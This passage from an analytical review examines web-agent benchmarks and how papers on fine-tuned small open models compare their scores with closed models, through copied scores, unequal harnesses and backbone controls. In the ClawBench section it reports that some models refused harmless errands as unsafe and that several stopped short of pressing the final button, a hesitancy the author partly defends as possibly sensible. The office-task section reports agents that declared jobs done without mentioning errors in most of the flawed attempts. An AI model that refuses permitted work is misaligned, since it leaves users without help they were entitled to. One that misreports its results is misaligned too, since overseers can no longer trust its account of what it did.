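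Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average but all of them in only 44.5% of tasks. The best small open-weight model, Qwen-3.5-9B, completed 13.5% of tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an older model that ByteDance trained specifically to operate screens, completed 1.0%, so specialised training alone does not enable a small model to complete tasks this long. Jang and colleagues didn't test models trained only for web navigation, because many tasks require abilities those models lack, such as keeping several tabs open. This excludes some of the fine-tuned agents that would be most useful to compare.

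*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can finish errands that have consequences, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Its 153 tasks run on 144 live websites. For each task, a person first completes the errand and identifies the request that the browser sends to the site's server at the final click. The agent works on the real site until it triggers the same request, which a browser extension copies and blocks so that the site never receives it.

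A judge model then compares the agent's attempt and the captured request with the person's. An order to the wrong address fails. An attempt that never reaches the final click also fails, usually even if the site's defences blocked the agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the errands. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% of them, and GLM-5 came third with 24.2%. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results, but human graders gave it a slightly higher score, 34.6%, so bias towards its own work doesn't explain its lead.

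GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5% on ClawBench, although it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Odysseys by 33.5% to 31.0%. Odysseys ran each model with its developer's recommended settings, while ClawBench ran all eight models in one harness, OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 averaged 13 tool calls per task on ClawBench, while most of the other models averaged between 42 and 86. More than half of GPT-5.4's runs ended because the agent quit. The low score may therefore reflect another bad fit between model and harness.

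### Why office tasks reach 98% and everyday tasks 33%

By late 2026 the best agents made almost no mistakes on some browser tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and worked by clicking and typing. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but couldn't find fair ones that separated the top models.

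| Test | Where the agent works | What the score counts | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, December 2026 | Microsoft's office apps | correct items in the saved files | 98 |
| WebArena-Pro, November 2026 | 20 private applications | tasks that meet every criterion | 62.3 |
| Odysseys, April 2026 | several live sites per task | tasks that meet every requirement | 44.5 |
| ClawBench, April 2026 | 144 live sites | errands completed correctly | 33.3 |

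Some of the gap between the first and last rows is due to progress, since the models in the ClawBench paper are at least a generation older. Partial credit explains little of the gap for the highest scores, even though the office score counts correct items instead of finished tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks and lost all its points on the other two, which involve following a drawn line.

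Claude Opus 5.5 also shares first place on WebArena-Pro, with GPT-6.1 Sol, but at 62.3%. WebArena-Pro uses private applications that don't need to block bots, so even the top models fail more than a third of the tasks without facing the hazards of the live web.

Several features of the tasks probably contribute. WebArena-Pro allows 50 browser actions, while most office tasks allow 120 turns, each of which can include several actions. Its developers also discarded any task that a test agent solved on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.2% on the roughly one-third of tasks that involve more than one application, and 65.7% on the rest. It solved only 15% of the 20 tasks that depended on audio. The agent can get a transcript of a recording, but a transcript contains little information about how a song sounds.

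The office tasks are also unusually well defined. The agent gets a short brief, all the files it needs, and two hours to work in three familiar programs. It can correct a wrong number after typing it. The apps are real commercial web software, as in WorkArena, so a site is not hard to operate just because it is live.

ClawBench poses difficulties that spreadsheet tasks don't. Agents got stuck at bot checks and kept repeating the same action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. Some models refused harmless tasks as unsafe. Six of the eight models often reached the confirmation page but didn't press the button. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit on 69 of its 153 runs.

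ClawBench counts it as a failure when an agent is reluctant to press "Place order", though this caution may be sensible in a product that should check with its owner first. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to act as well as skill. Fine-tuning could raise a model's score above that of a cautious frozen model by making it more willing to act, without making it any better at using websites.

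In the office study, the agent reported the job as done and mentioned no problem in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points. Artificial Analysis attributes most of the lost points to models misreading values on the screen.

A newer version of ClawBench scores whether an agent sends the right kind of final request separately from whether the request's contents are correct. It has 130 tasks on 63 platforms. In May 2026, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard listed one run, by a model called Owl Alpha. The agent sent the right kind of request, such as an order or a booking, in 48.5% of the tasks, but the contents were correct in only 18.5%.

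Published ClawBench scores lag behind model releases. A September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), still led with the 33% from the original paper. Neither that figure nor the Owl Alpha run comes from a model that reached 98% on the office tasks. How many everyday errands those models can finish on live sites is still unknown.

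## Score tables in papers on fine-tuned open models

Most claims that a small trained model rivals a large one rest on a single results table. It usually lists a few closed models at the top, other open models below them and the new model at the bottom, with a column for each benchmark. The authors often tested only some of these models themselves and took the other scores from other papers, so the rows differ in tools, limits and dates as well as in the model. Putting the scores in one table makes them look as if they all came from the same test.

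A score table in a paper on a fine-tuned open model is observational evidence. In an experiment, a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, so any difference in the outcome comes from that change or from chance. In an observational comparison, the things compared already differ in several ways, and readers can't tell from the outcome alone which difference mattered. A hospital with a low death rate may have better surgeons or healthier patients, and a browsing agent with a high score may likewise have better weights, a better search tool or a more lenient judge.

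### Five tables

Two of the five examples here are search agents. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 15.3% on BrowseComp. In *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached 31.6% with NestBrowse-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

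The other three operate live websites from screenshots. On the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.0% for a 9-billion-parameter model. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a family of agents from the research institute Ai2, with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest scored 75.3% on the same benchmark, according to *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) on the French news site Le Fil IA.

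All five papers compare their models favourably with larger ones. The table below gives the conditions for these comparisons. "Not stated" means the information is not in the paper's main text. The fifth column gives the newest general-purpose closed model in each main comparison.

| Model | Closed-model scores | Tools and limits | Attempts per task | Newest closed model | Prompt tuning for rivals |
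|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoAgent, September 2025 | copied | tools differ; limits not stated | average of 4 for InfoAgent; not stated for others | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | not stated |
| NestBrowse, December 2025 | some copied; which ones not stated | tools differ; 100 tool calls for NestBrowse, not stated for others | 1 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | not stated |
| OpenWebRL, June 2026 | copied | page formats differ; 30 or 100 steps | not stated | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | not stated |
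| BrowserForge, August 2026 | not stated | 30 steps for BrowserForge; not stated for others | not stated | GPT-5 (August 2025) | not stated |
| MolmoWeb 2, December 2026 | rerun on Online-Mind2Web, copied on Odysseys | unclear | 1 for MolmoWeb 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | unclear |

When a table includes copied scores, the tests were run on different dates, which matters because all of these benchmarks use the live web. Yang and colleagues warn that changes to the websites may affect comparisons with earlier results on WebVoyager, the oldest benchmark they use.

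### Copied scores

A copied score depends on the set-up used to measure it. For example, the InfoAgent and NestBrowse tables give different scores for Claude Sonnet 4. On BrowseComp, it scores 14.7% in one table and 12.2% in the other. On Xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark, it scores 53.0% and 64.6%. This may not be a mistake, since the two teams may have copied scores from different tests. But a gap of 11.6 points for the same frozen model is larger than many of the leads reported in such tables.

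GPT-5 varies even more on Online-Mind2Web:

| How GPT-5 operated the sites | Success (%) | Where the score appears |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 planned, and a smaller model, UGround, located items on the screen | 33.3 | BrowserForge |
| Accessibility tree, 30 steps | 41.9 | OpenWebRL |
| SeeAct harness | 42.3 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| Screenshot with numbered labels on the page's controls, 100 steps | 57.7 | OpenWebRL |

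BrowserForge-9B, at 38.0%, beats the lowest of the four GPT-5 scores and loses to the other three, so whether it outperforms GPT-5 depends on which score is in the table. OpenWebRL-4B beats all four, by 9 to 34 points depending on the score.

The grading method can differ as well as the set-up. The BrowserForge table gives 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator and 30.0% for Browser Use. Xue and colleagues published the same figures in 2025, so Tang and colleagues very likely copied them. Xue and colleagues had people grade the two agents' attempts, while Tang and colleagues graded their own model with an automatic judge, WebJudge-7B, but the caption attributes every score in the column to WebJudge-7B.

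Copying scores also makes it easy to compare models only on benchmarks where the new one does better. The InfoAgent abstract lists scores on three benchmarks and describes the model as outperforming WebSailor-72B, an earlier search agent about five times its size. InfoAgent scores higher on BrowseComp (15.3% to 12.0%), but WebSailor-72B scores higher on the other three benchmarks for which the paper's table has both scores, including Xbench-DeepSearch (55.0% to 40.4%).

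### Better tools for the new model

Developers usually spend months on a new model's harness and search tools, but any scores they copy for rival models were obtained without that work. An experiment in the NestBrowse paper shows how much such work can raise a score. Most of the open search agents in the paper's main table can only search and visit pages, while NestBrowse can also click on items and fill in forms. A single page can exceed the model's context limit, so an inner loop reads each page NestBrowse opens in pieces and passes on only the text relevant to the current goal.

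Li and colleagues tested the NestBrowse harness on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, without training it. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the model scored 46.6% with an ordinary browser harness and 73.8% with NestBrowse's. In the GAIA column of the main table, 46.6% would rank last and 73.8% would rank second, behind NestBrowse-30B-A3B at 75.7%. On Xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 40.0% to 71.0%, compared with 75.0% for NestBrowse-30B-A3B.

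Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends critically on how an agent accesses and organizes information, as well as on model size. Their experiment supports this, so much of NestBrowse's lead over other agents in the main table could come from the harness. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is more informative about the models because both used the same harness. In that comparison, the smaller trained model is only 2 to 4 points ahead.

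The OpenWebRL table marks each copied score with the paper it came from. The Qwen3-VL rows have no mark, so Yang and colleagues presumably ran those models themselves. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, is a frozen open-weight model that also served as the teacher for the first stage of OpenWebRL's training. It scored 63.7% on Online-Mind2Web with 30 steps, while the best closed system in the table, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, scored 58.3% with 100 steps.

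The Qwen model may really have been better at using websites than every closed model listed, or the OpenWebRL set-up may have raised its score. After each action, the harness gives the model a text description of what changed on the page, and it keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning in context. When Yang and colleagues trained versions without these features, removing the feedback lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 8.0 points and removing the earlier reasoning lowered it by 23.7. The closed models might also have gained from these features, but there is no way to tell from their copied scores.

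OpenWebRL-4B beat the Qwen model by 3.3 points on Online-Mind2Web (10 tasks out of 300), 7.3 points on DeepShop, a shopping benchmark, and 7.7 points on WebVoyager. The paper emphasizes a lead of more than 30 points over earlier open agents, but the smaller leads over Qwen are better evidence that a small trained model can match a large frozen one. They compare a 4-billion-parameter model with a 235-billion-parameter one under what appear to be the same conditions.

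Unequal conditions can also disadvantage the new model. Most of the closed systems in the OpenWebRL table had a limit of 100 steps, while OpenWebRL-4B had 30. Gemini 3 Flash, listed at both limits, scored 34.8% on Online-Mind2Web with 30 steps and 44.8% with 100. Yang and colleagues could have shown a larger lead by listing only the 30-step results.

For InfoAgent, Zhang and colleagues built their own search service, which extracts the most relevant passages from each page. They also trained a version of the model with a simple tool that retrieves Wikipedia passages. With the same weights, this version scored 1.0% on BrowseComp using the Wikipedia tool and 6.7% using the team's own service. This 5.7-point difference is larger than InfoAgent's lead over WebSailor-72B.

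None of these four papers describes, in its main text, any attempt to find a better prompt or harness for a rival. Developers may favour the new model without intending to, because they keep fixing their own agent's failures but leave a copied baseline as it was. A fairer test would allow a fixed number of attempts to improve each rival's prompt, using practice tasks outside the benchmark, and report the number for each.

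### Old rivals

A paper can take months to write, and new closed models appear in the meantime. The highest closed-model score on BrowseComp in the NestBrowse table is 51.5%, which Deep Research achieved in April 2025. By the time the paper came out in late December, OpenAI had reported 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro. NestBrowse-30B-A3B was therefore about 46 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with 20 points behind the best closed system in the table.

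The open models chosen for comparison can also be out of date. In August 2026, Tang and colleagues described GUI-Libra-8B, which scored 36.7% on Online-Mind2Web, as the strongest earlier open-source method. Two months before, the OpenWebRL paper had reported 67.0% for OpenWebRL-4B. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two papers used different browser set-ups, and OpenWebRL's included a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs. Still, the 30-point gap is large enough that a comparison with the strongest open agents should include OpenWebRL-4B.

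The claim "Our model outscored GPT-5" can remain true for years, but "Small open models have caught up with closed ones" requires a comparison with a current closed model and can become false as soon as a new one comes out. Readers can easily mistake the first kind of claim for the second, particularly when a paper refers to "proprietary systems" without giving their release dates.

### MolmoWeb 2 against Claude Opus 4.6

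The 27-billion-parameter MolmoWeb 2 model completed 46.0% of the tasks on Odysseys, a benchmark of long errands across several live sites. The published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 44.5%. Odysseys has 200 tasks, so the scores correspond to 92 and 89 tasks, a lead of three for the open model.

Claude Opus 4.6's score of 44.5% on Odysseys comes from the benchmark's developers, who tested each model in April with its maker's recommended settings. Ai2 did not run Claude on the benchmark, according to *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR. Ai2 published the result for its own model, MolmoWeb 2, in December. That model works from the current screenshot and a text record of its last 30 steps. The two scores therefore come from different harnesses and months, and some of the websites probably changed in between.

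An appendix to the technical report contains a second set of scores for the same model, including 34.5% on Odysseys, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.0% to 41.0%. The whole interval is below Claude Opus 4.6's 44.5%. The forum post's author suspects that the two MolmoWeb 2 scores come from different evaluation settings. If so, the difference in settings changed the model's score by 11.5 points, almost eight times its lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

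The same reversal happens on Online-Mind2Web, where the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8%, below MolmoWeb 2's main score of 75.3% but above its appendix score of 63.0%. Ai2 itself ran Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark, which makes the comparison better than the one on Odysseys. However, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged the test and also decided which attempts earned a reward during MolmoWeb 2's training. That training may have taught MolmoWeb 2 to do what this judge accepts, an advantage Claude Opus 4.6 did not have.

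In one of Ai2's set-ups, MolmoWeb 2, which anyone can download, completed about as many of the long Odysseys tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in the benchmark's original test. That is notable because the best small open-weight model in the original test completed only 13.5%. The result doesn't establish that MolmoWeb 2 is the better agent, because the test conditions differed. Even if they had matched, a three-task lead would be too small, since Ai2 ran each benchmark only once and a single run is more affected by luck than an average of several.

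MolmoWeb 2's 1.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on Odysseys doesn't establish that open models had caught up with closed ones by December 2026. Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4.7, 5 and 5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 shares first place on WebArena-Pro. If Claude Opus 5.5 completed 60% of the Odysseys tasks (an invented figure), MolmoWeb 2 would be 14 points behind it, and someone who needed an agent for long errands might choose differently.

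Comparing against a newer closed model would not change other findings. According to Le Fil IA, reinforcement learning raised the 27-billion-parameter model's Odysseys score from 37.8% to 46.0%. That gain is evidence about the training regardless of Claude Opus 5.5's score, because a controlled before-and-after test doesn't require a closed model.

### In defence of the tables

Researchers have good reasons to include closed models they can't test properly. In *MolmoWeb*, the report on the first version of Ai2's web agent, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues point out that the most capable web agents rely on proprietary models whose training data and methods are secret, so nobody outside the company can retrain such a model or check what it learned from. Some systems, such as Deep Research, come as finished products with their own tools, so researchers can't run them in another harness. The NestBrowse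 table lists the tools behind its two Claude scores as "not reported".

Leaving these systems out would also make many small models look better than they are. In the InfoAgent table, OpenAI's o3 scores 50.9% on BrowseComp, more than three times InfoAgent's own score. Even a rough comparison can establish a gap that large. Copied scores are least reliable for comparing models whose scores are close, which is also when a paper is most likely to describe its model as competitive.

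Cost is another reason for copying scores. Yang and colleagues list expensive evaluation through paid interfaces among the barriers to open research. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that a single run on Online-Mind2Web could cost as much as $1,577, so running all the closed systems in Yang and colleagues' table on three benchmarks could cost thousands of dollars. But GPT-5's run on Online-Mind2Web cost $171, and one OpenWebRL training run used about $545 worth of calls to its judge model. A team with that budget could afford to rerun at least one strong closed model in its own harness, which would help readers interpret the copied scores.

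Some papers caution against treating the closed models as part of a fair test. Li and colleagues include them "for reference", and Tang and colleagues call theirs an upper-reference point, separate from the controlled comparisons. This is reasonable if the rest of the paper treats them that way. But Tang and colleagues also write that their 9-billion-parameter model "clears" strong proprietary references, including GPT-5 with UGround, and they take the small models' results as a sign that data quality matters more than parameter count. An uncontrolled comparison can't support that conclusion. Their controlled experiments, which vary the training data while keeping the backbone fixed, are better evidence that the data helped.

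The tables can also help buyers, who compare complete systems and so don't need every model to have the same harness. But buyers would want to see rival models that are on sale now, each in its best available set-up. In August 2026, GPT-5's score of 33.3% with UGround was of little use to a buyer because another set-up had already reached 57.7%.

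## Experiments that compare a fine-tuned model with its own starting point

When a fine-tuned model and its untrained backbone run in the same harness on the same tasks, any difference between their scores comes from the extra training or from chance. A frozen large model can't serve as this control, because it also differs from the fine-tuned model in size, age and developer. Write $S(\theta, H)$ for the score of a model with weights $\theta$ in harness $H$. If training changes a small model's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, its lead over a frozen large model with weights $\phi$ is

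$$S(\theta_1,H)-S(\phi,H)=\underbrace{S(\theta_1,H)-S(\theta_0,H)}_{\text{gain from training}}+\underbrace{S(\theta_0,H)-S(\phi,H)}_{\text{backbone's lead before training}}$$

Before fine-tuning, the backbone can score higher or lower than the frozen model it is compared with. A new small model may beat an old large one without any browsing training, and the fine-tuned version then starts with that lead. Without the backbone's own score, readers can't tell how much of the fine-tuned model's score came from the training.

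### Early comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning

In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues compared a prompted model with trained agents on WebShop. Their prompted 540-billion-parameter PaLM bought the right product in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 29.1% for an agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations and 28.7% for a version that also went through reinforcement learning. But the trained agents, whose scores came from the original WebShop paper, used much smaller models and didn't write out their reasoning. When PaLM acted without writing thoughts, it scored 30.1%, about the same as the trained agents. Since nobody trained PaLM on WebShop, the comparison doesn't show whether training or prompting works better there.

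The other comparison used only PaLM models. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter versions on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts at HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from two or more Wikipedia pages. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat the 62-billion model under every prompting method they tried, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model also beat the 540-billion model under every method.

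Fine-tuning also changed which method worked best. With prompting alone, the two smaller models did worse with ReAct than with any of three simpler methods, but after fine-tuning, ReAct was their best method. A model's score before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor guide to its score afterward. Yao and colleagues did not fine-tune the 540-billion-parameter model, so they could not say whether it would have regained its lead.

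Worked examples in the prompt can also give a frozen model task-specific help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, to how closely the examples resemble the test tasks. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect performance. A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning should therefore control the examples as well as the model.

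*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same models and the same number of examples. Earlier studies had concluded that fine-tuning generalises worse to unfamiliar data, but they had compared large prompted models, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with fine-tuned models of around 350 million parameters. Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of model from the OPT family, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each model 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as training data. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The test on unfamiliar data used sentence pairs designed to fool models that rely on the words the two sentences share.

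With examples from the RTE dataset, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 percentage points on the unfamiliar test, but it beat the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model by only 2 points. At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat prompting by 11 points. Comparing models of different sizes had made fine-tuning look worse than it was.

These were classification tasks with one-word answers, so the results don't predict how well fine-tuning works for browsing. But papers on browsing agents can make the same mistake in either direction, for example by crediting training with a lead that the backbone already had.

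### How much of a 9-billion-parameter model's lead came from training

The April 2026 WebArena study by Lù and Reddy has enough controls to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the strength of the starting model. Its main claim is that their fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter student, at 41.5%, surpasses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness. Before fine-tuning, the student scored 31.0%, so training added 10.5 points.

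| Frozen model | WebArena score (%) | Untrained backbone's lead (points) | Trained student's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | −0.5 | +10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0 | −5.0 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (the teacher) | 51.2 | −20.2 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8 | −22.8 | −12.3 |

The backbone, Qwen3.5-9B, scored only half a point below GPT-4o before Lù and Reddy trained it. It came out in 2026 and GPT-4o in 2024, so two years of progress in small models explain much of the surprising result that a small model beat GPT-4o. The training put the model ahead, but it would not have been enough with a much weaker backbone. The same gain closed about half the gap to the newer Gemini models.

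Lù and Reddy acknowledge that their comparison with the older closed models mixes the effect of fine-tuning with improvements between model generations. The GPT-4o and Claude scores also come from runs 6 to 12 months earlier, in an older version of BrowserGym.

Their earlier student learned from the same teacher but used an older backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and scored 36.2%. It would have led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 points, less than one task out of 381. Switching to the newer backbone, Qwen3.5-9B, added 5.3 points, about half as much as training added to that model.

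The effect is larger in the comparison with Go-Browse, an earlier agent that other researchers had fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On all 812 WebArena tasks, Go-Browse scored 21.7% and the new student scored 42.1%, which Lù and Reddy describe as nearly doubling the previous best open-weight result. But the student's base model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 30.2% before training, so it was already ahead of Go-Browse by 8.5 of the 20.4 points. The two agents also received pages in different formats. Without the base model's score, a reader might credit the whole improvement to better training data.

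### What the training data contributed

Lù and Reddy also varied the training data while keeping the backbone fixed, which helps explain the 10.5-point gain. They created the data by having a language model invent 250 people, explore the WebArena sites in the role of each one, and write tasks that person might want done. One task, for a graphic designer, was to find a forum post about urban exploration and reply with a comment on the value of texture.

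Each task came with a hint about what success would look like, such as a reply visible on the post's page. Gemini 3 Pro attempted each task without seeing the hint, and a judge model then used the hint to decide whether to keep the attempt.

| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| 285 successful attempts | 32.0 |
| 715 successful attempts | 37.0 |
| 1,430 successful attempts | 40.2 |
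| All 2,322 successful attempts | 41.5 |
| 2,999 attempts, including failures | 37.0 |
| All successful attempts, with the reasoning removed | 33.6 |
| All successful attempts, with each block of reasoning cut to 250 characters | 26.8 |
| Attempts by the same teacher with a larger thinking budget | 24.4 |

Learning the harness's command format probably explains little of the gain from fine-tuning here. The 285 attempts contain more than 2,000 steps, which should be enough to learn the format, but training on them raised the score by only 1 point. The score kept rising with more data, though by less and less.

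Training could also make the model worse. Letting the teacher think for longer produced almost as many training examples, but the resulting student scored 6.6 points below its own backbone. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking internally, leaving less in the text the student learned from. All these students were trained on WebArena's own sites, so familiarity with the sites was not enough to produce a gain.

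The main gain varied by site. The score rose by 18.8 points on the copy of GitLab and 18.0 on the shop's management system, but by only 2 to 5 points on the forum, the shop and the map. In one task on the management system, the untrained model spent ten actions opening filters and answered with the wrong order, while the trained model clicked the right order on the dashboard and answered in two actions.

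### Sites the model had not practised on

Lù and Reddy tested the student on four other benchmarks. MiniWoB consists of tiny artificial tasks, such as entering a time in a form. VisualWebArena has different tasks from WebArena but includes the same kinds of shop and forum. WorkArena and WorkArena++ run on ServiceNow, which the student never saw in training, so they better test whether its skills carry over.

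| Benchmark | Backbone (%) | Trained student (%) | Gain (points) | Untrained Qwen3.5-27B (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena L1 | 33.3 | 51.5 | +18.2 | 57.0 | 79.4 |
| WorkArena++ L2 | 2.2 | 9.7 | +7.5 | 18.9 | 40.0 |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5 | 33.9 | +5.4 | 37.4 | 47.9 |
| MiniWoB | 63.2 | 69.0 | +5.8 | 70.9 | 77.1 |

The 18.2-point gain on WorkArena L1, the set of simple office tasks, is larger than the gain on WebArena. This gain can't come from remembering where WebArena's buttons are. Lù and Reddy take it as evidence that the student learned general skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables.

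The breakdown by task suggests that training helped with some kinds of task much more than others. The student solved 60 more of the 330 tasks than its backbone did, and 35 of those were catalogue orders, where its score rose from 52 to 87 out of 90. It solved one of the 60 list-filtering tasks both before and after training. WebArena's shopping tasks also involve choosing options and completing a purchase, so the student's practice should have helped most with ordering.

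The backbone was also unusually weak on this test. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B did no better than untrained Qwen3.5-4B, and 10 points worse than the older Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which scored 43.3% without this training. More than half of the 18.2 points gained from training therefore brought Qwen3.5-9B level with a slightly smaller, older model, and a user could have got that part of the gain by choosing a different backbone.

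On the longer tasks of WorkArena++ L2, the student's score was more than four times its backbone's but less than a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Almost all the improvement came from one category, in which the agent has to filter records and identify a problem. The student recognised none of the 26 impossible tasks, while untrained Qwen3.5-27B got half of them right. This may be because the training data contained only successful attempts at tasks based on things that existed on the sites, and so would include few examples of an agent correctly giving up.

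The student's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't extend to ServiceNow tasks either. Claude scored 56.4% on WorkArena L1, about 5 points more than the student. On WorkArena++ L2, Claude scored 38.8% on 147 of the tasks, while the student scored 9.7% on the full set of 185. The claim that the student surpasses Claude 3.5 Sonnet is true of WebArena and VisualWebArena, but not of web tasks in general.

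### The same training data on several backbones

Researchers have also compared trained search agents with their backbones. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of three sizes with supervised fine-tuning on questions designed to have no shortcuts. A question with many clues may still be easy if one clue gives away the answer. In one of their examples, the agent has to find a year that meets four conditions, but a search on the first regular colour television broadcasts leads straight to 1951.

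To avoid this, Deng and colleagues chose obscure subjects, took clues from separate sources and replaced exact names and dates with vaguer descriptions. They then had a strong agent try each draft question and revised those it solved with too few searches. The final training set contains 40,000 successful attempts, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher.

| Backbone | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch | WideSearch ($F_1$) |
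|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.2 → 74.4 | 40.3 → 74.6 | 78.0 → 81.0 | 53.3 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.4 → 75.2 | 55.4 → 75.6 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 58.4 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.9 → 83.3 | 63.2 → 83.6 | 82.7 → 87.0 | 62.3 → 74.1 |

All twelve scores rose, but the gains on the two BrowseComp tests were much larger than the others. On those two tests, the harness used context management. If the agent ran out of turns without an answer, the harness cleared the agent's history and restarted it, up to five times. Deng and colleagues therefore also ran the backbones and the trained models without context management. Training then raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on the model, compared with 17.8 to 21.2 points with context management.

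The runs without context management are cleaner evidence than the main table, which follows each benchmark's or model's official protocol where one exists, so its rows may not all share the same conditions. These runs also show that the gain from training depends on the harness as well as the weights. The gain that a before-and-after test measures in one harness may be several times larger or smaller in another.

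Deng and colleagues then put their training data on the backbones that three rival agents had used:

| Backbone | Rival agent | Rival's BrowseComp score (%) | FORT-Searcher's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | REDSearcher | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Apodex-1.0-mini | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | BigBang-v1 | 76.5 | 83.3 |

FORT-Searcher leads REDSearcher by 25.9 points when it uses its newest backbone. The lead is 19.8 points when both use REDSearcher's backbone, so 6.1 points came from the newer model. That is close to the 5.3 points that a newer backbone added in the WebArena study.

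The remaining 19.8 points may not all come from better questions, since the two agents could also differ in their teachers, amounts of data and test conditions. In a stricter experiment, Deng and colleagues trained one backbone on different sets of 3,000 attempts, always with the same teacher and method. When the attempts averaged 100 searches or page visits, the model reached 60.7% on BrowseComp with existing open datasets and 63.9% with the new questions. The question design therefore added 3.2 points in that test, a much better estimate of its effect than the 20-point lead over a rival.

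### A harness that holds the backbone back

Running the backbone in the trained model's harness can exaggerate the benefit of training if the harness suits only the trained model. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write long research reports with citations. Their pipeline lets the model make up to ten tool calls to search the web, read pages and search scientific papers. They also tested the untrained backbone with simple retrieval, in which a system finds relevant text and gives it to the model.

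| Model and set-up | Long reports, average of four benchmarks | Short answers, average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | 36.5 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B in the DR Tulu pipeline | 31.9 | 47.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5's attempts | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 61.3 |

In the same pipeline, the two stages of training together raised the score for long reports by 33.7 points, which is the effect of changing only the weights. But the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, wrote better reports with simple retrieval than with the pipeline, so some of that gain only made up for the pipeline's harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 16.5 with simple retrieval and 5.9 with the pipeline. The trained model's gain over Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval was 29.1 points, a more useful figure for someone deciding whether to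 replace Qwen3-8B with the trained model.

For short answers, the pipeline nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's score before any training. The finished agent scored 34.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval, but 20.7 of those points came from the pipeline. Comparing only these two systems would have wrongly attributed the whole gain to training.

Long-report scores rose substantially after training on only 5% of the supervised data, or about 800 attempts, which suggests that the model quickly learned to work with the pipeline. In the WebArena study, by contrast, 285 attempts made almost no difference. The reinforcement learning that followed used only questions that call for long reports, but it also raised short-answer scores by 3.3 points.

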